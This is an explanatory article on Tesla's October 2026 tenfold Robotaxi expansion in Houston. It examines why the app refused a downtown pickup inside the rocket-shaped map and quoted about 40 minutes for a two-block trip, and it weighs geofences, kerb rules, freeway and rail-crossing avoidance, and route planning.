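# Tesla's October 2026 Robotaxi expansion in Houston and the downtown pickups its app refused

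## The Houston service and its October 2026 expansion

On 26 October 2026, Tesla expanded the Houston area of Robotaxi, its self-driving ride-hailing service, about tenfold, and the map included downtown for the first time. Two days later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* that the app had refused a downtown pickup well inside that map and had quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block trip. Both observations come from one rider, Ethan McKanna, a former Tesla employee who created Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts robotaxis and records waiting times. How useful the larger map is to other riders depends on which spots the app accepts, which roads the cars use and how many cars share the area.

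### Robotaxis, geofences and service maps

Tesla's Robotaxi service (in lower case, "robotaxi" means any self-driving taxi) opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a human safety monitor in each car. In January 2026 Tesla began running some of the Austin cars without monitors, and by November it offered driverless rides in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers, which Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributes to California's rules.

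A "driverless" car carries passengers with no human driver or safety monitor inside, but people may still assist or drive it remotely. In *Tesla's Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*, Dnistran cites Wired's findings from letters that self-driving car developers sent to Senator Ed Markey about their remote staff. According to those findings, Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the cars, while six other companies insisted that theirs only give advice, which the software can use or ignore.

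Robotaxi operators confine their cars with a geofence, a digital boundary within which the cars may carry riders. In software, a geofence is usually a list of coordinates that form a closed shape, so a program can check whether any location is inside it. The published service area is the area where the operator tells the public it offers rides. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the two areas may well coincide, but there is no technical requirement that they match.

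Location is also only one of the limits on a self-driving system. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the full set of roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the developer means the system to work. According to Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences*, Tesla's service in the spring of 2026 shut down whenever it rained, and Houston has more than 100 rainy days in an average year. On such a day, even a rider in the middle of the published area might not get a car.

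Even in good weather, the app may refuse a pickup at a point inside the service area. The car needs somewhere to stop near the rider and a route there over roads that the operator lets it use. A bus lane may take up the whole kerb, construction may close the street, or the only sensible approach may be a freeway that the operator has ruled out. The operator may also be holding a district back until it has done more testing there. An outline of the service area doesn't show these restrictions. These are general reasons for a refusal, and McKanna's test does not show which of them, if any, applied in downtown Houston.

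Riders would want to know the served share, the fraction of places inside the published service area where the app accepts a pickup. Anyone could estimate it by dropping a few hundred pins at random across the map and counting how many the app accepts. One refused pin shows that the served share in Houston was below 100% at that moment, but not whether the app was refusing a few spots or most of downtown. McKanna's view is closer to the second. Lambert reports that McKanna thinks operators' maps are often "kind of fake", because the cars do not go everywhere inside the published shape, and that Houston's is probably the worst he has seen. His ranking deserves some weight because he looks at such maps constantly, but it is still an impression.

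### The April launch in the suburbs

When GovTech's *Houston Gets Key Role in Tesla's Plans for Driverless Robotaxis* described Tesla's plan to bring driverless cars to Houston, the company's cars in Austin still had safety drivers, whom Tesla hoped to phase out by the end of 2025. The Houston service opened on Saturday 18 April 2026, the same day as the one in Dallas.

The announcement, on Tesla's Robotaxi account on X, included two maps of the service boundaries and two videos of Model Y SUVs driving in the two cities with nobody in the front seats. CTV News noted that Tesla did not disclose the fleet size or prices. At first, reporters could not tell whether ordinary rides would also run without a safety monitor, but later coverage describes the Houston service as driverless from the start.

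The Houston zone was in northwest Harris County, nearly 14 miles from downtown. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* put it at roughly 24 square miles, including Jersey Village, Willowbrook and five and a half miles of FM 1960, a busy suburban road. Electrek and Dnistran both gave 25 square miles. A small difference is to be expected when a company publishes an image of a zone without stating its area and others have to measure it.

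Very few cars served the zone. Axios, citing Robotaxi Tracker, reported two vehicles, and on 20 April Dnistran, also relying on an outside tracker, found one Model Y. A rider in Willowbrook could in principle take a Robotaxi to a shop on FM 1960 if a car was free, but not to an office in central Houston.

Why Tesla started in the suburbs is unclear, and the company did not answer Axios' questions about its Houston operations. Joann Muller, who covers transportation for Axios, read the launch as a conservative move by a company that still had to perfect its driving software, and noted that Tesla was due to report its quarterly earnings four days later. General caution about city centres does not explain the choice very well, because the Dallas zone, which opened on the same day and was about the same size, included all of downtown Dallas.

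### The rocket-shaped map

Tesla kept the Houston boundary unchanged for six months. On the morning of 26 October, its Robotaxi account posted "Houston, we have liftoff" above a map comparing the old and new areas, and said the larger area was already live. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, describes the new area as a rocket. The April zone forms the nose cone, and a long body runs southeast from it to downtown and Bellaire, where it widens into fins. The rocket refers to Houston's place in the history of spaceflight. Tesla had also made a joke of its Austin map in July 2025, when it expanded the area into a shape that people immediately compared to a penis. According to the San Antonio Current, the company officially described that shape as an upside-down "T".

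The map's joke shape is relevant to the refused pickup. An operator that draws its boundary around the streets it is ready to serve will normally get an irregular outline, because it has to follow roads, rivers and rail lines. A boundary that forms a recognisable picture was probably shaped partly on purpose. If Tesla chose the outline partly for its looks, it may have included some areas to complete the picture. This is an inference from the shape alone, as the post that announced the map contained no explanation of how Tesla had drawn it. Tesla may instead have selected the rocket shape from a larger region where its cars could already drive well.

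The most detailed description of the new area is in 凤凰网's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026), a report by the technology site IT Home on the Chinese news portal Phoenix. It gives an increase from about 25 to 254 square miles, or 916%. The boundary starts near Copperfield and Jersey Village in the northwest and takes in downtown and Bellaire. It reaches almost to Missouri City in the southwest and stops at the edges of Pasadena and South Houston in the east. About 1.2 million people live inside. Both of the city's main airports, George Bush Intercontinental and William P. Hobby, lie outside, so the expansion did not add airport trips, one of the most common reasons to call a taxi.

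The population figure counts people whose homes are inside the boundary, but the app may still refuse some of those locations.

The Chinese report's figure for the Dallas service area is a reason to check its numbers. It gives 31 square miles, which Dnistran had already published in April. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (2026) recorded that by 29 August Elon Musk was reposting a comparison in which the Dallas area had grown by 158%. If the comparison started from the April zone, Dallas had about 80 square miles by then, and the report's figure was two months out of date.

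The error probably does not affect the Houston figure. The report mentions Dallas only in passing, where a writer could easily have used an old number, whereas the Houston area was the day's news. The starting figure of 25 square miles also matches what others measured in April. Tallies of Tesla's service areas from early December 2026 still list 254 square miles for Houston, next to an updated 150 for Dallas, but the Houston number may come from the same measurement, so this is weak confirmation. "About 250 square miles" is a safe reading, and "about tenfold" holds either way.

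Tesla reached that size in a new way. In Austin, according to Electrek, the company started with 20 square miles and took most of a year to expand gradually to 245. In Houston, it expanded by the same amount in one day.

Tesla had little experience carrying paying passengers on the new streets. According to its safety report, cited by 凤凰网, the Houston fleet had driven itself nearly 226,000 miles by mid-October. That is roughly 1,250 miles a day for the whole fleet over the six months since launch, and about 7% of the 3.3 million miles that Tesla's cars had by then driven without supervision in all cities. Tesla probably tested downtown without passengers, but until 26 October the Houston cars could carry riders only in the suburban zone around Jersey Village and Willowbrook.

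### Cars on the new map

Robotaxi Tracker counted 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston on the day of the expansion, according to Lambert. The site relies on reports from the public, so the number is an estimate of the cars in service, not a Tesla figure. It is up from one or two cars in April and amounts to one car for about every 35,000 residents of the new area.

The count of 34 appears to be the latest for Houston alone, and the map does not seem to have changed since. On 12 November, Tesla extended service to 24 hours a day in all eight of its driverless markets, including Houston. This relaxed one limit of the operational design domain, but the same cars had to cover more hours.

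Tesla's Houston service does not yet use the Cybercab, the two-seat car without steering wheel or pedals that Tesla designed for Robotaxi rides. Photographs from October showed Cybercabs testing and waiting in the city, but they were not taking riders. On 19 November, when Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Dallas, Kothari reported that only Austin and Dallas had the new car and that all the other Robotaxi cities, including Houston, had the Model Y.

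Statewide records suggest that the Houston fleet may have grown since October, but they do not confirm it. On 21 October the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles listed 362 Tesla Model Ys authorized for driverless operation. By 4 December it listed 734, along with 1,224 Cybercabs. The registry covers cars that Tesla is allowed to deploy, whether or not they are carrying passengers, and does not show which city each car works in. Some of the additional Model Ys may have gone to Fort Worth, where Tesla opened on 2 November, or to San Antonio, where it opened a week later. By early December those two service areas totaled 418 square miles, considerably more than Houston's.

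## How the app accepts or refuses a pickup point

To use the larger map, a rider needs the Robotaxi app to accept a pickup point, the exact spot where it will send a car. Tesla's short instructions for requesting a ride do not explain why the app accepts some spots and refuses others. Most of the evidence comes from riders and reporters who have tried to book.

### The steps of a request

According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, the rider opens the app, enters a destination "within the displayed service area", reviews the estimated fare and wait, and confirms. The app then notifies the rider that a car is on its way. The rider walks to what Tesla calls the designated pickup location, where the car waits for seven minutes. If the rider has not arrived by then, Tesla may cancel the ride. At the car, the rider checks the license plate, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride". Tesla's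 *Rider Guide* (2026), written for the Cybercab and dated 4 September, gives the same steps for requesting a car.

Neither set of instructions has a step for choosing the pickup point, although the app lets riders choose it by moving a map until the pin is on the spot they want. Since version 26.5.0, released at the end of May 2026, they can also type in a name or an address. Reed (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi App 26.5.0 Adds Pickup Spot Search*, expected the search to help most in dense districts, where a few meters can determine whether a pickup goes smoothly. Reed writes for BASENOR, a Tesla accessories shop whose reports on the app draw on posts by Tesla enthusiasts.

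The car does not always stop at the pickup point. Teslarati's *Tesla rolls out update to Robotaxi service* reports that in July 2025 the Austin cars began pulling up wherever the rider's phone was, rather than driving strictly to the point listed in the app. Elon Musk confirmed the change in reply to a rider, Owen Sparks. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Updates Robotaxi App, Adds Adaptive Pick-Ups and More* (2025), a car had come right up to Sparks although the pin was farther ahead. Reed describes a similar adjustment in an April 2026 version, which lets the car move its stopping place closer to the rider. Tesla also added walking directions to pickup and drop-off points, which Asianet Newsable described as helpful in crowded areas that cars have trouble reaching.

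The app must accept a pickup point before the car sets off, even if the car can adjust where it stops by a few meters. McKanna's test in downtown Houston failed because the app refused the pickup.

### Other ways for a request to fail

The app often turns riders away because it has no car to send. Molla's *Tesla Robotaxi demand outpacing supply in Austin and San Francisco* reports that riders in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area got the message "High service demand. Please come back later" in September 2025, the week Tesla opened the service to the general public. Reporters for Reuters and Bloomberg got the same message in the spring of 2026, and the Reuters reporter also saw "no rides available nearby". By August, some riders could join a queue when demand was high, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi App Queue Update* (2026).

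The app can also reject a destination. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* describes a Dallas rider, posting as TexasTSLA, whose app displayed the message "destination exceeds vehicle's remaining service time" at 9:30 one evening in August. This limit depended on the car's remaining service hours, so it may come up less often now that Tesla runs the service around the clock.

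A ride can fail even after the app confirms it. When the Houston service covered only its suburban zone, a Reuters reporter got one ride there on a weeknight and then tried to book a second. The app offered her the same car, 13 minutes away, and later canceled the ride. She searched for another 30 minutes, found nothing and ordered an Uber. In Austin, a Bloomberg reporter's car arrived at a Tesla showroom but did not start the trip. A remote assistant advised the reporter to hail a new ride, according to the Bloomberg account carried by Insurance Journal, *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

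The Bloomberg reporter also found that cars sometimes stopped across the street or several buildings away, even with free parking out front. One car, hailed from a coffee shop, parked out of view on a different street. A rider may use up much of the seven-minute limit looking for the car.

The table compares these failures. Its last two columns are an interpretation of the messages, because Tesla's instructions do not define them.

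| What the rider meets | Likely problem | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Location not available" | The app will not send a car to that spot | Moving the pin |
| "High service demand" or "no rides available nearby" | Too few free cars | Waiting, or joining a queue |
| "Destination exceeds vehicle's remaining service time" | The trip would outlast the car's hours | A nearer destination, or another time |
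| The car stops some distance away | The car cannot or does not stop at the pickup point | Walking to it |

More cars would shorten the queue, but they would do nothing for a rider whose pickup point the app refuses.

### McKanna's downtown pin

McKanna traveled to Houston after the 26 October expansion and took rides to test the service. His post about the service area is dated 28 October, but Lambert, in an article published that morning, writes that McKanna posted it the night before. A difference in time zones probably explains the mismatch. Either date puts the test within about two days of the expansion.

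McKanna attached a video of the app with a pickup pin in downtown Houston, well inside the shape Tesla had published. The app refused the pin with the message "Location not available. Move the map to select a different location."

In the text of the post, McKanna called the map "fake" but conceded that other operators' maps are partly fake too. He described Houston as "probably by far the most egregious" case he had seen, though Lambert's summary of the remark leaves out "probably".

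Lambert says the map includes parts of downtown where the service won't pick riders up. The video shows only one refused pin, and his broader claim depends on McKanna's judgment of what he found in the city.

In McKanna's sense, a map is "fake" to the extent that the cars don't serve all of it, and the video shows a small example of this. Many readers will also take the word to mean that Tesla set out to mislead people, but the video is not evidence of intent. A company could produce the same gap by drawing its outline carelessly or by closing a street after publishing the map.

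The app must have refused the pin based on information it already had about the location, unless the refusal was a software fault. It refused the pin before assigning a car, so the reason can't have been something an arriving car detected at the kerb, such as a parked truck. A shortage of cars is also unlikely, because the app has other messages for that and, on the same visit, it quoted McKanna about 40 minutes for the two-block trip.

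### The ride to Dallas City Hall

A Reuters reporter in Dallas had run into a similar gap five months earlier, in the spring of 2026, and in that case a Tesla employee partly explained it. Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* describes his trip from Southern Methodist University to Dallas City Hall, about five miles and typically a 20-minute drive. He opened the app at 4:55 on a Monday afternoon. The app took 36 minutes to find a car, which was 19 minutes away, and the drive took nearly 35 minutes because the car avoided the main expressway. The car let him out at a parking lot, a 15-minute walk from City Hall.

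When the reporter pressed the support button and asked, the agent said that the area was "restricted" and that the service was still in "the beta version". But the area was inside the Dallas map that Tesla had posted on social media a month earlier.

He tried two other downtown destinations. Both times the app showed in advance that he would have to walk about 15 minutes from the drop-off. On the trip to a farmers' market, the car left him on the far side of a freeway, and the suggested walking route ran beneath littered overpasses.

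These were drop-offs, so they do not show that the Dallas app would have refused a pickup at City Hall. In Dallas the app accepted the trip and moved the drop-off point, whereas in Houston it rejected the pin and left McKanna to find another. In both cases, the service would not directly serve a place inside its published service area.

In Dallas, three destinations came with 15-minute walks, which is about three quarters of a mile at an ordinary pace. That is much farther than a car would need to go to get around a bus stop or a row of parked vans, so Tesla was probably keeping its cars out of a sizeable part of downtown Dallas at the time. The agent did not give a reason, and the restriction may have covered only some streets or certain hours.

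Austin riders had a similar problem from the first day. Tesla's rules for the June 2025 launch, which Carscoops reprinted, let riders request a trip to or from anywhere in the geofenced area except airports, but some of the invited riders that day complained of distant pickup points. Fortune (2025) describes two of them, Herbert Ong and Xander Sky, walking to find their car because it would not pick them up on the main road nearby.

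Some later cases looked more like a fault in the app. In *Here's how to get around the Tesla Robotaxi pickup location bug*, Ali writes that in the summer of 2025 riders could place the pin only on spots Tesla had already defined. When Chuck Cook, a well-known tester of Tesla's driving software, was trying to leave San Francisco airport, the nearest pickup point he could find was a 10-minute walk away. Gail Alar had a similar problem in Austin, but got a pickup after walking around a little and refreshing the app. Ali treats both as the same bug. Alar's case fits that description, but Cook's may not, because airports usually control where commercial drivers can collect passengers.

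### Why the app might refuse a spot

A self-driving service usually has to choose a stopping place twice. When a rider requests a pickup, the software can only check the kerb and the route against information it already has. When the car arrives, it has to check whether the space is free. It has to balance safety against walking distance, since the safest kerb may be a long walk away and the closest may require stopping in a lane of traffic.

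Tesla first made that compromise with fixed spots, then began adjusting them to the rider's position. Tesla watchers who examined the app's code in March 2026 found references to a feature named "Smart Stops". According to BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi App 26.2.0* (2026), it would let the car suggest a safer place nearby when the requested one was unsuitable. Unreleased code is weak evidence of what riders get, and the message in McKanna's video contained no suggested place, only a request to move the map.

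There are several possible reasons for the downtown refusal, and they differ in how much evidence supports them.

An app could reasonably refuse a pin with **no legal or safe kerb**, such as one beside a bus stop, loading zone, hydrant or garage entrance, all of which are common in city centers. But there is usually an acceptable kerb around the corner, so moving the pin a short distance would be better than refusing it. Lambert describes McKanna's pin only as downtown and well inside the map, which is too general to check against the city's kerb rules.

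**Light rail and one-way streets.** Trains run along several downtown Houston streets, including Main Street, and a car that stops on or beside the tracks could block them. Insurance Journal reports that Musk admitted to a related weakness in April 2026, saying that Robotaxis were sometimes "scared to cross railroads". He was speaking about the service in general, and crossing a railroad is a different problem from sharing a street with trams. Most downtown streets are also one-way, which can force a car into a detour or put the rider on the wrong side of the road. This can slow a pickup but only occasionally makes one impossible.

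**Construction.** Musk also said that a car could loop endlessly when construction blocked its road. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, written for police, fire crews and similar agencies, has a section on redirecting or geofencing the cars because of road closures and construction. Closing a street to the cars this way could make the app refuse a pin while the published map stayed the same. Nothing so far connects such a closure to the place McKanna tried.

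Tesla may have published the outline before it was ready to carry riders on every street inside it. The Dallas agent's answer shows that the company has done something similar before. It also did so in Austin, where its driverless cars worked in only part of the service area from January 2026 until early June, when Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, announced that riders could hail them throughout the area. In the meantime, cars with safety monitors could cover the rest of Austin's service area. Houston has no monitored cars, so if Tesla set a similar limit there, the app would refuse pickups outside it.

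This reason is more likely than Musk's public claims suggest, because a company can believe that its software will cope with unfamiliar streets and still want to check some of them first. Musk has said that Tesla's technology "works anywhere", which, if true, would give Tesla little cause to hold back streets in the middle of Houston. He has also criticized the slower method of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which maps a city in detail and tests extensively before it opens there. But on the April earnings call, Reuters notes, he also described Tesla's approach as "cautious", with the aim of avoiding injuries and deaths.

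The refusal may have been a software fault, since Alar's experience shows that the app has wrongly refused locations before. A test of one pin could easily miss such a fault. If McKanna tried several spots during his visit, he would have been less likely to miss it, but the video shows only one.

The app seems most likely to have refused the pickups because Tesla had not yet opened the streets involved. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Tesla had enlarged the service area tenfold in a day without first carrying passengers downtown, and it had left gaps inside its maps in two other Texas cities. The only evidence in Houston that the kerb, rail lines or one-way streets caused the refusals is that these obstacles exist downtown.

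Testing more pins would help to separate these explanations. If the app refused one side of a street and accepted the other, the kerb would be the likely cause. Refusals all along Main Street would suggest the rail line, and a solid block of refused streets would suggest that Tesla was withholding service from a district. The tester would need to repeat the test after refreshing the app, to check for a temporary fault, and again some weeks later, because a construction closure should eventually end.

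### Refusing a ride and showing the gaps

There is a good case for letting the app refuse some pickup points. A driverless car has fewer ways to deal with a bad stop than a human driver, who can phone the passenger, wave from across the road or wait half a block away. In the meantime, the car may block traffic or leave the passenger to cross it on foot.

Tesla's Robotaxis have made several such stops in Texas. On one of the Bloomberg reporter's trips in Austin, the car ended the ride in an alley instead of on the street and held up a truck trying to get through. TexasTSLA posted a video from the April launch in Dallas and said it showed a Robotaxi missing its exit and trying to pull over beside traffic moving at 80 to 90 miles per hour. In August he filmed another stopped in the middle of the road. Electrek also reports that the car missed the drop-off on one of his rides and that a support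 worker had to drive it to the destination remotely.

Refusing a pickup point when the rider sets the pin inconveniences the rider very little by comparison. In Houston, McKanna learned within seconds that he would have to choose another spot, and someone in a hurry could have opened a different app. The Reuters reporter in Dallas had already spent an hour and a half on his trip when he got out of the car and asked why City Hall was so far away.

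The objection to Tesla is that riders should be able to see such gaps before they plan a trip. In its App Store description, Tesla tells riders to download the app to see where the service is available and to make sure they are "within the service area shown in the Robotaxi app". A person who follows that advice downtown can still be refused. The problem is probably worst on the trip home, when someone who rode in from Jersey Village for dinner discovers that no car will pick them up at the corner near the restaurant where they were dropped off.

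Tesla could easily show the larger gaps on a map, since the app already has to accept or refuse each pin and digital maps can display an area with holes in it. Tesla's June 2025 rules for Austin explicitly excluded airports. A similar line, such as "no pickups yet in parts of downtown", would have warned Houston riders.

If Tesla's map showed every small restriction, it would be cluttered and often out of date, because roadworks begin and end, and a kerb that allows pickups at noon may be a bus lane at five. That is a reasonable defense for leaving out a closed kerb or a week of construction. It is a much weaker defense for leaving out a whole district that stays off limits for weeks, because such a district is large enough to draw and changes slowly.

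Tesla's legal terms give riders little protection in either case. Slashdot quotes the 2025 version, in which Tesla warned that riders "may not always be delivered to their intended destinations" and reserved the right to change or cancel rides at its discretion. It offered the service "as is" and "as available". These clauses may limit what a rider can claim from Tesla, but riders can't use them to work out from the map whether a car will come.

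Tesla also has a reason to prefer the larger outline, because investors and the press closely follow the size of its service areas. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies self-driving vehicles and teaches law at the University of South Carolina, said in June 2026 that Tesla's Texas service seemed to be mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors. The service had 59 cars in three cities at the time and has grown a great deal since. Tesla still has an incentive to announce a big area, but that doesn't prove it knowingly included streets it would not serve.

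Tesla does not appear to have replied publicly to McKanna. It also gave no comment to Reuters or Bloomberg for their spring reports. But in August, its Robotaxi account publicly told Reggie Overton, who calls himself a Tesla ambassador, that it had refunded a ride he had complained about. His post had drawn more than 630,000 views by then.

No published follow-up shows whether the refused spot has since opened. Tesla could have opened it without announcing it or changing the outline, because the map already included the spot. A rider in downtown Houston could check by placing the pin in the app where it sits in McKanna's video.

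## Why a trip of two blocks can take 40 minutes

McKanna also got a quote of about 40 minutes for a two-block trip in Houston. Lambert describes it as time McKanna would have spent in the car, so it does not seem to include the wait for one. Downtown Houston has about 16 blocks to the mile, so if the trip was downtown, the distance was roughly an eighth of a mile, a three-minute walk. A car driving there directly in 40 minutes would average about a fifth of a mile per hour, and traffic is almost never that slow. Either the car was going to take a much longer route, or the estimate was wrong.

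### Planning a route around forbidden roads

Navigation software represents a street network as junctions joined by links, one for each stretch of road. A one-way street is a link that works in only one direction. Each link has a value, usually the expected driving time, and the software plans a trip by searching for the route with the lowest total.

The classic method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the starting point. At each step, the program picks the unsettled junction with the shortest known route from the start, settles it, and records the length of that route. It then checks whether going through that junction gives a shorter route to any of its neighbors. When the program settles the destination, it has found the shortest route. Modern planners use faster versions of the same method.

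An operator can keep its cars off a road by deleting it from the route planner's network, so that no route includes it, or by adding a time penalty for using it. With a 10-minute penalty, a car will still use the road, but only when every alternative takes at least 10 minutes longer. Tesla discloses little about how its planner works. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists routing, along with the trip and the fare, among the things the company calculates from location data.

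Deleting a few links can make a short trip much longer. In an invented example, two street corners lie on opposite sides of a railway, and a car can cross the tracks in three places. The trip takes one minute by the direct crossing and three minutes by the next street over. The third crossing is a bridge four miles away, so a car that uses it has to drive four miles out and four back, which takes 40 minutes at 12 mph.

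If the operator forbids the direct crossing, the trip takes two minutes longer and the rider probably does not notice. If it then forbids the next crossing too, the trip jumps from three minutes to 40. A ban causes a long delay only when it removes the last permitted route nearby.

The length of the detour depends mostly on how far away the bridge is, and hardly at all on how far apart the two corners are. A three-mile trip straight across the same tracks would also require about eight extra miles of driving, but the detour is much easier to notice on a two-block trip.

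### The 70-minute ride in Austin

A rider in Austin had a similar detour in September 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, recounts the rider's post on the city's Reddit forum. The rider had booked a Cybercab from 99 Ranch Market to the Domain, both in north Austin and normally about 10 minutes apart by highway. The car went far south through East Austin instead, and the ride took 70 minutes. It cost $20, which Lambert calls roughly the market rate. The rider joked that the car had held him hostage, although passengers can end a Robotaxi ride at any time.

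Other riders in the thread attributed the long trip to the roads that Tesla's cars avoid, and the original poster agreed. The cars do not use Austin highways such as MoPac and US-183, and riders believe they also avoid level crossings, where a road crosses railway tracks at the same height. The Red Line, a commuter railway, lay between the market and the Domain. The poster said the car drove parallel to the line "the whole way" until it could cross on a bridge in East Austin.

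Either restriction alone would probably have lengthened trips much less. A car that avoided only highways could have crossed the tracks on ordinary streets, and one that avoided only level crossings could have taken the highway. With both restrictions, the car had no nearby way across, as in the example with the distant bridge.

The rider's account is good evidence of the route, since he was in the car. The reason for the route is a guess, because Tesla has not confirmed that its cars avoid level crossings. It is a good guess, since avoiding highways would not by itself make a car drive past one crossing after another. If the riders are right, the restriction must be a complete ban or a very large penalty, because the car drove for about an extra hour to avoid the tracks.

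### The 66-minute estimate

In August, Reggie Overton, the Tesla ambassador whose ride Tesla later refunded, had a destination 2.3 miles away and an estimated trip time of 66 minutes. That is about 2 mph, slower than walking. Electrek reports that he called support, who told him the figure was a bug. The estimate fell briefly to 16 minutes, "but the actual route never changed", and it soon rose to 57. A support worker could see the 57-minute estimate but had no way to reroute the car, and suggested that Overton leave a review. His group changed the destination, got out and took an Uber.

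The "bug" could be either of two faults. The planner may have chosen a sensible route and the app shown a wildly wrong time for it. Or the planner may have chosen a very long route, in which case the 66- and 57-minute estimates were realistic and the brief 16-minute estimate was wrong. Driving 2.3 miles in 16 minutes means averaging just under 9 mph, which is believable for a direct route on busy streets. A 57-minute drive at 12 mph would cover more than 11 miles.

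Overton called it "clearly a routing problem", which supports the long-route explanation. But nobody finished the trip, so the true driving time is unknown. His case does show that the estimate can change by 40 minutes or more while the route stays the same, so a single estimate from the app is weak evidence of how long a ride would take.

The cars have also had trouble following a route. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a video that the Dallas rider TexasTSLA posted in April. His car tried to drop him 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times before support took over. Road restrictions would not explain the circling, since the best available route never passes the same building five times.

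### Whether the cars use freeways

Tesla may carry passengers on fewer roads than its documents suggest its cars can use. In its plan for first responders, dated 27 April 2026, Tesla defines the operational design domain to include all public roads, "such as freeways, highways, city streets, and rural roads". The *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) warns that a car may take longer to pull over if it is on a highway, but the guide is for the whole of North America and may cover situations that do not arise yet.

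Reports from outside the company conflict on whether driverless Robotaxis can use highways. Robotaxis first used Austin's highways in the months after the June 2025 launch, with safety operators aboard. According to the electric-car site EVMagz, Tesla moved the operators from the passenger seat to the driver's seat for highway trips because the higher speeds leave less time to intervene. Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026) described the 3 June expansion as opening major highways, including Interstate 35, to driverless cars. In September, however, Lambert wrote that Robotaxis still could not drive on highways.

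Lambert's version is more convincing because it is newer and includes a ride that would have been an hour shorter by highway. Tesla North may have meant only that the enlarged geofence included highways, not that the cars drove on them. A rumor from August also fits Lambert's version. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Freeway Access May Be Coming to Texas Cities* repeats unconfirmed claims, attributed to a Tesla sales representative and another employee, that freeway access was coming soon to Houston, Austin and Dallas. Those claims would make little sense if Austin's driverless cars had been using Interstate 35 since June.

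In Dallas, the Reuters reporter's car avoided the main expressway on the way to City Hall, but TexasTSLA's April video of a missed exit suggests at least one car was on or beside a high-speed road.

Tesla's driverless cars therefore probably did not use freeways for ordinary trips as of mid-September. No later report appears to show them doing so in any of the eight driverless markets, including Houston. Tesla does not publish a list of the roads its cars avoid, so it could have lifted the restriction since then without announcing it.

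The restriction makes sense because a car on a freeway has to merge at speed and navigate interchanges, and it may have nowhere safe to stop for some distance if something goes wrong. Waymo, which has carried passengers on freeways without drivers, paused those rides in November 2026.

### Whether the cars use level crossings

The evidence that Tesla bars Robotaxis from level crossings is the Austin riders' explanation and Musk's remark in April that the cars were sometimes "scared to cross railroads". His remark could mean that the cars planned routes around crossings, or only that they hesitated when they reached one. The description of the operational design domain in Tesla's plan for first responders does not exclude crossings.

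Tesla would have had cause to impose a ban, because a driverless car has no safety observer to stop it if it fails to detect a train. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Robotaxi in Austin had tried to drive over a crossing as a train approached. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, wrote that the car "did not see that" and that the safety observer had to stop it.

Customers' cars have had the same problem. They run Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which shares its technology with Robotaxi but requires a driver to supervise. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a near miss in August 2026 involving the latest version. According to *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Lambert's report, the car approached a crossing at about 9 mph with the warning lights flashing, the horn sounding and the train in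 view. It slowed briefly and then tried to cross, and the driver, the podcast host Lei Xing, had to brake. In March, another Tesla in West Covina, California, had driven through a lowered barrier without braking.

NBC News had by then counted more than 40 cases of Teslas failing at railway crossings. It is hard to estimate the risk from this count because it doesn't include the number of crossings the cars handled correctly. An operator might still decide that a long detour is better than a small chance of a collision with a train. If Tesla made that decision, the Austin rider lost an hour because of it.

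### What these limits would mean in Houston

If Houston's Robotaxis stay off freeways, riders will notice it most on long trips. The suburban zone that Tesla opened in April is nearly 14 miles from downtown. Driving that distance would take 14 minutes on a freeway at an average of 60 mph, or 42 minutes on surface streets at 20 mph. The October map put both places in one service area, but a Robotaxi rider may spend three times as long traveling between them as a driver who takes the freeway.

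A car would rarely need a freeway to travel two blocks. Interstates 10, 45 and 69 form a ring around downtown, but much of the ring is elevated and ordinary streets pass underneath.

Railways are a bigger concern. Houston is a major freight hub, and many of its streets cross freight tracks at ground level. One line runs beside Hempstead Road from the northwestern suburbs toward the center, so it follows the long body of the rocket. A car that avoided level crossings could drive alongside that line for miles before reaching a bridge or an underpass, much as the Cybercab did in Austin.

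Most of the tracks downtown are for light rail. The line on Main Street crosses two others, on Capitol and Rusk. Travis Street and Fannin Street are each one block from Main, on opposite sides, so a trip between them is two blocks long and crosses the rails. If Tesla's planner did not let the car cross those rails, the car would have to drive alongside them until it found a way over or under. The tracks continue south at street level for several miles. Interstate 45 passes over Main Street at the southern edge of downtown, but a car barred from freeways could not use that bridge.

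This would produce a quote like McKanna's, but only if Tesla treats a tram line like a railway. Drivers cross the downtown tracks at ordinary traffic lights, whereas the documented problems occurred at railway crossings with warning lights or barriers. A ban on crossing Main Street would also affect a large share of downtown trips, so other riders should be getting absurd quotes too, but McKanna's is the only one to attract attention so far.

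### What McKanna may have seen

It is also unclear whether the 40 minutes was an estimate of the trip time or of the wait for the car. In September, Lambert wrote that the app shows a price at booking but no trip time, so riders discover a detour only once they are on it. This matches Tesla's App Store description, in which the time shown at confirmation is the ETA, the estimate of when the car will reach the pickup point. But six weeks later, Lambert described McKanna's 40 minutes as part of a "trip quote".

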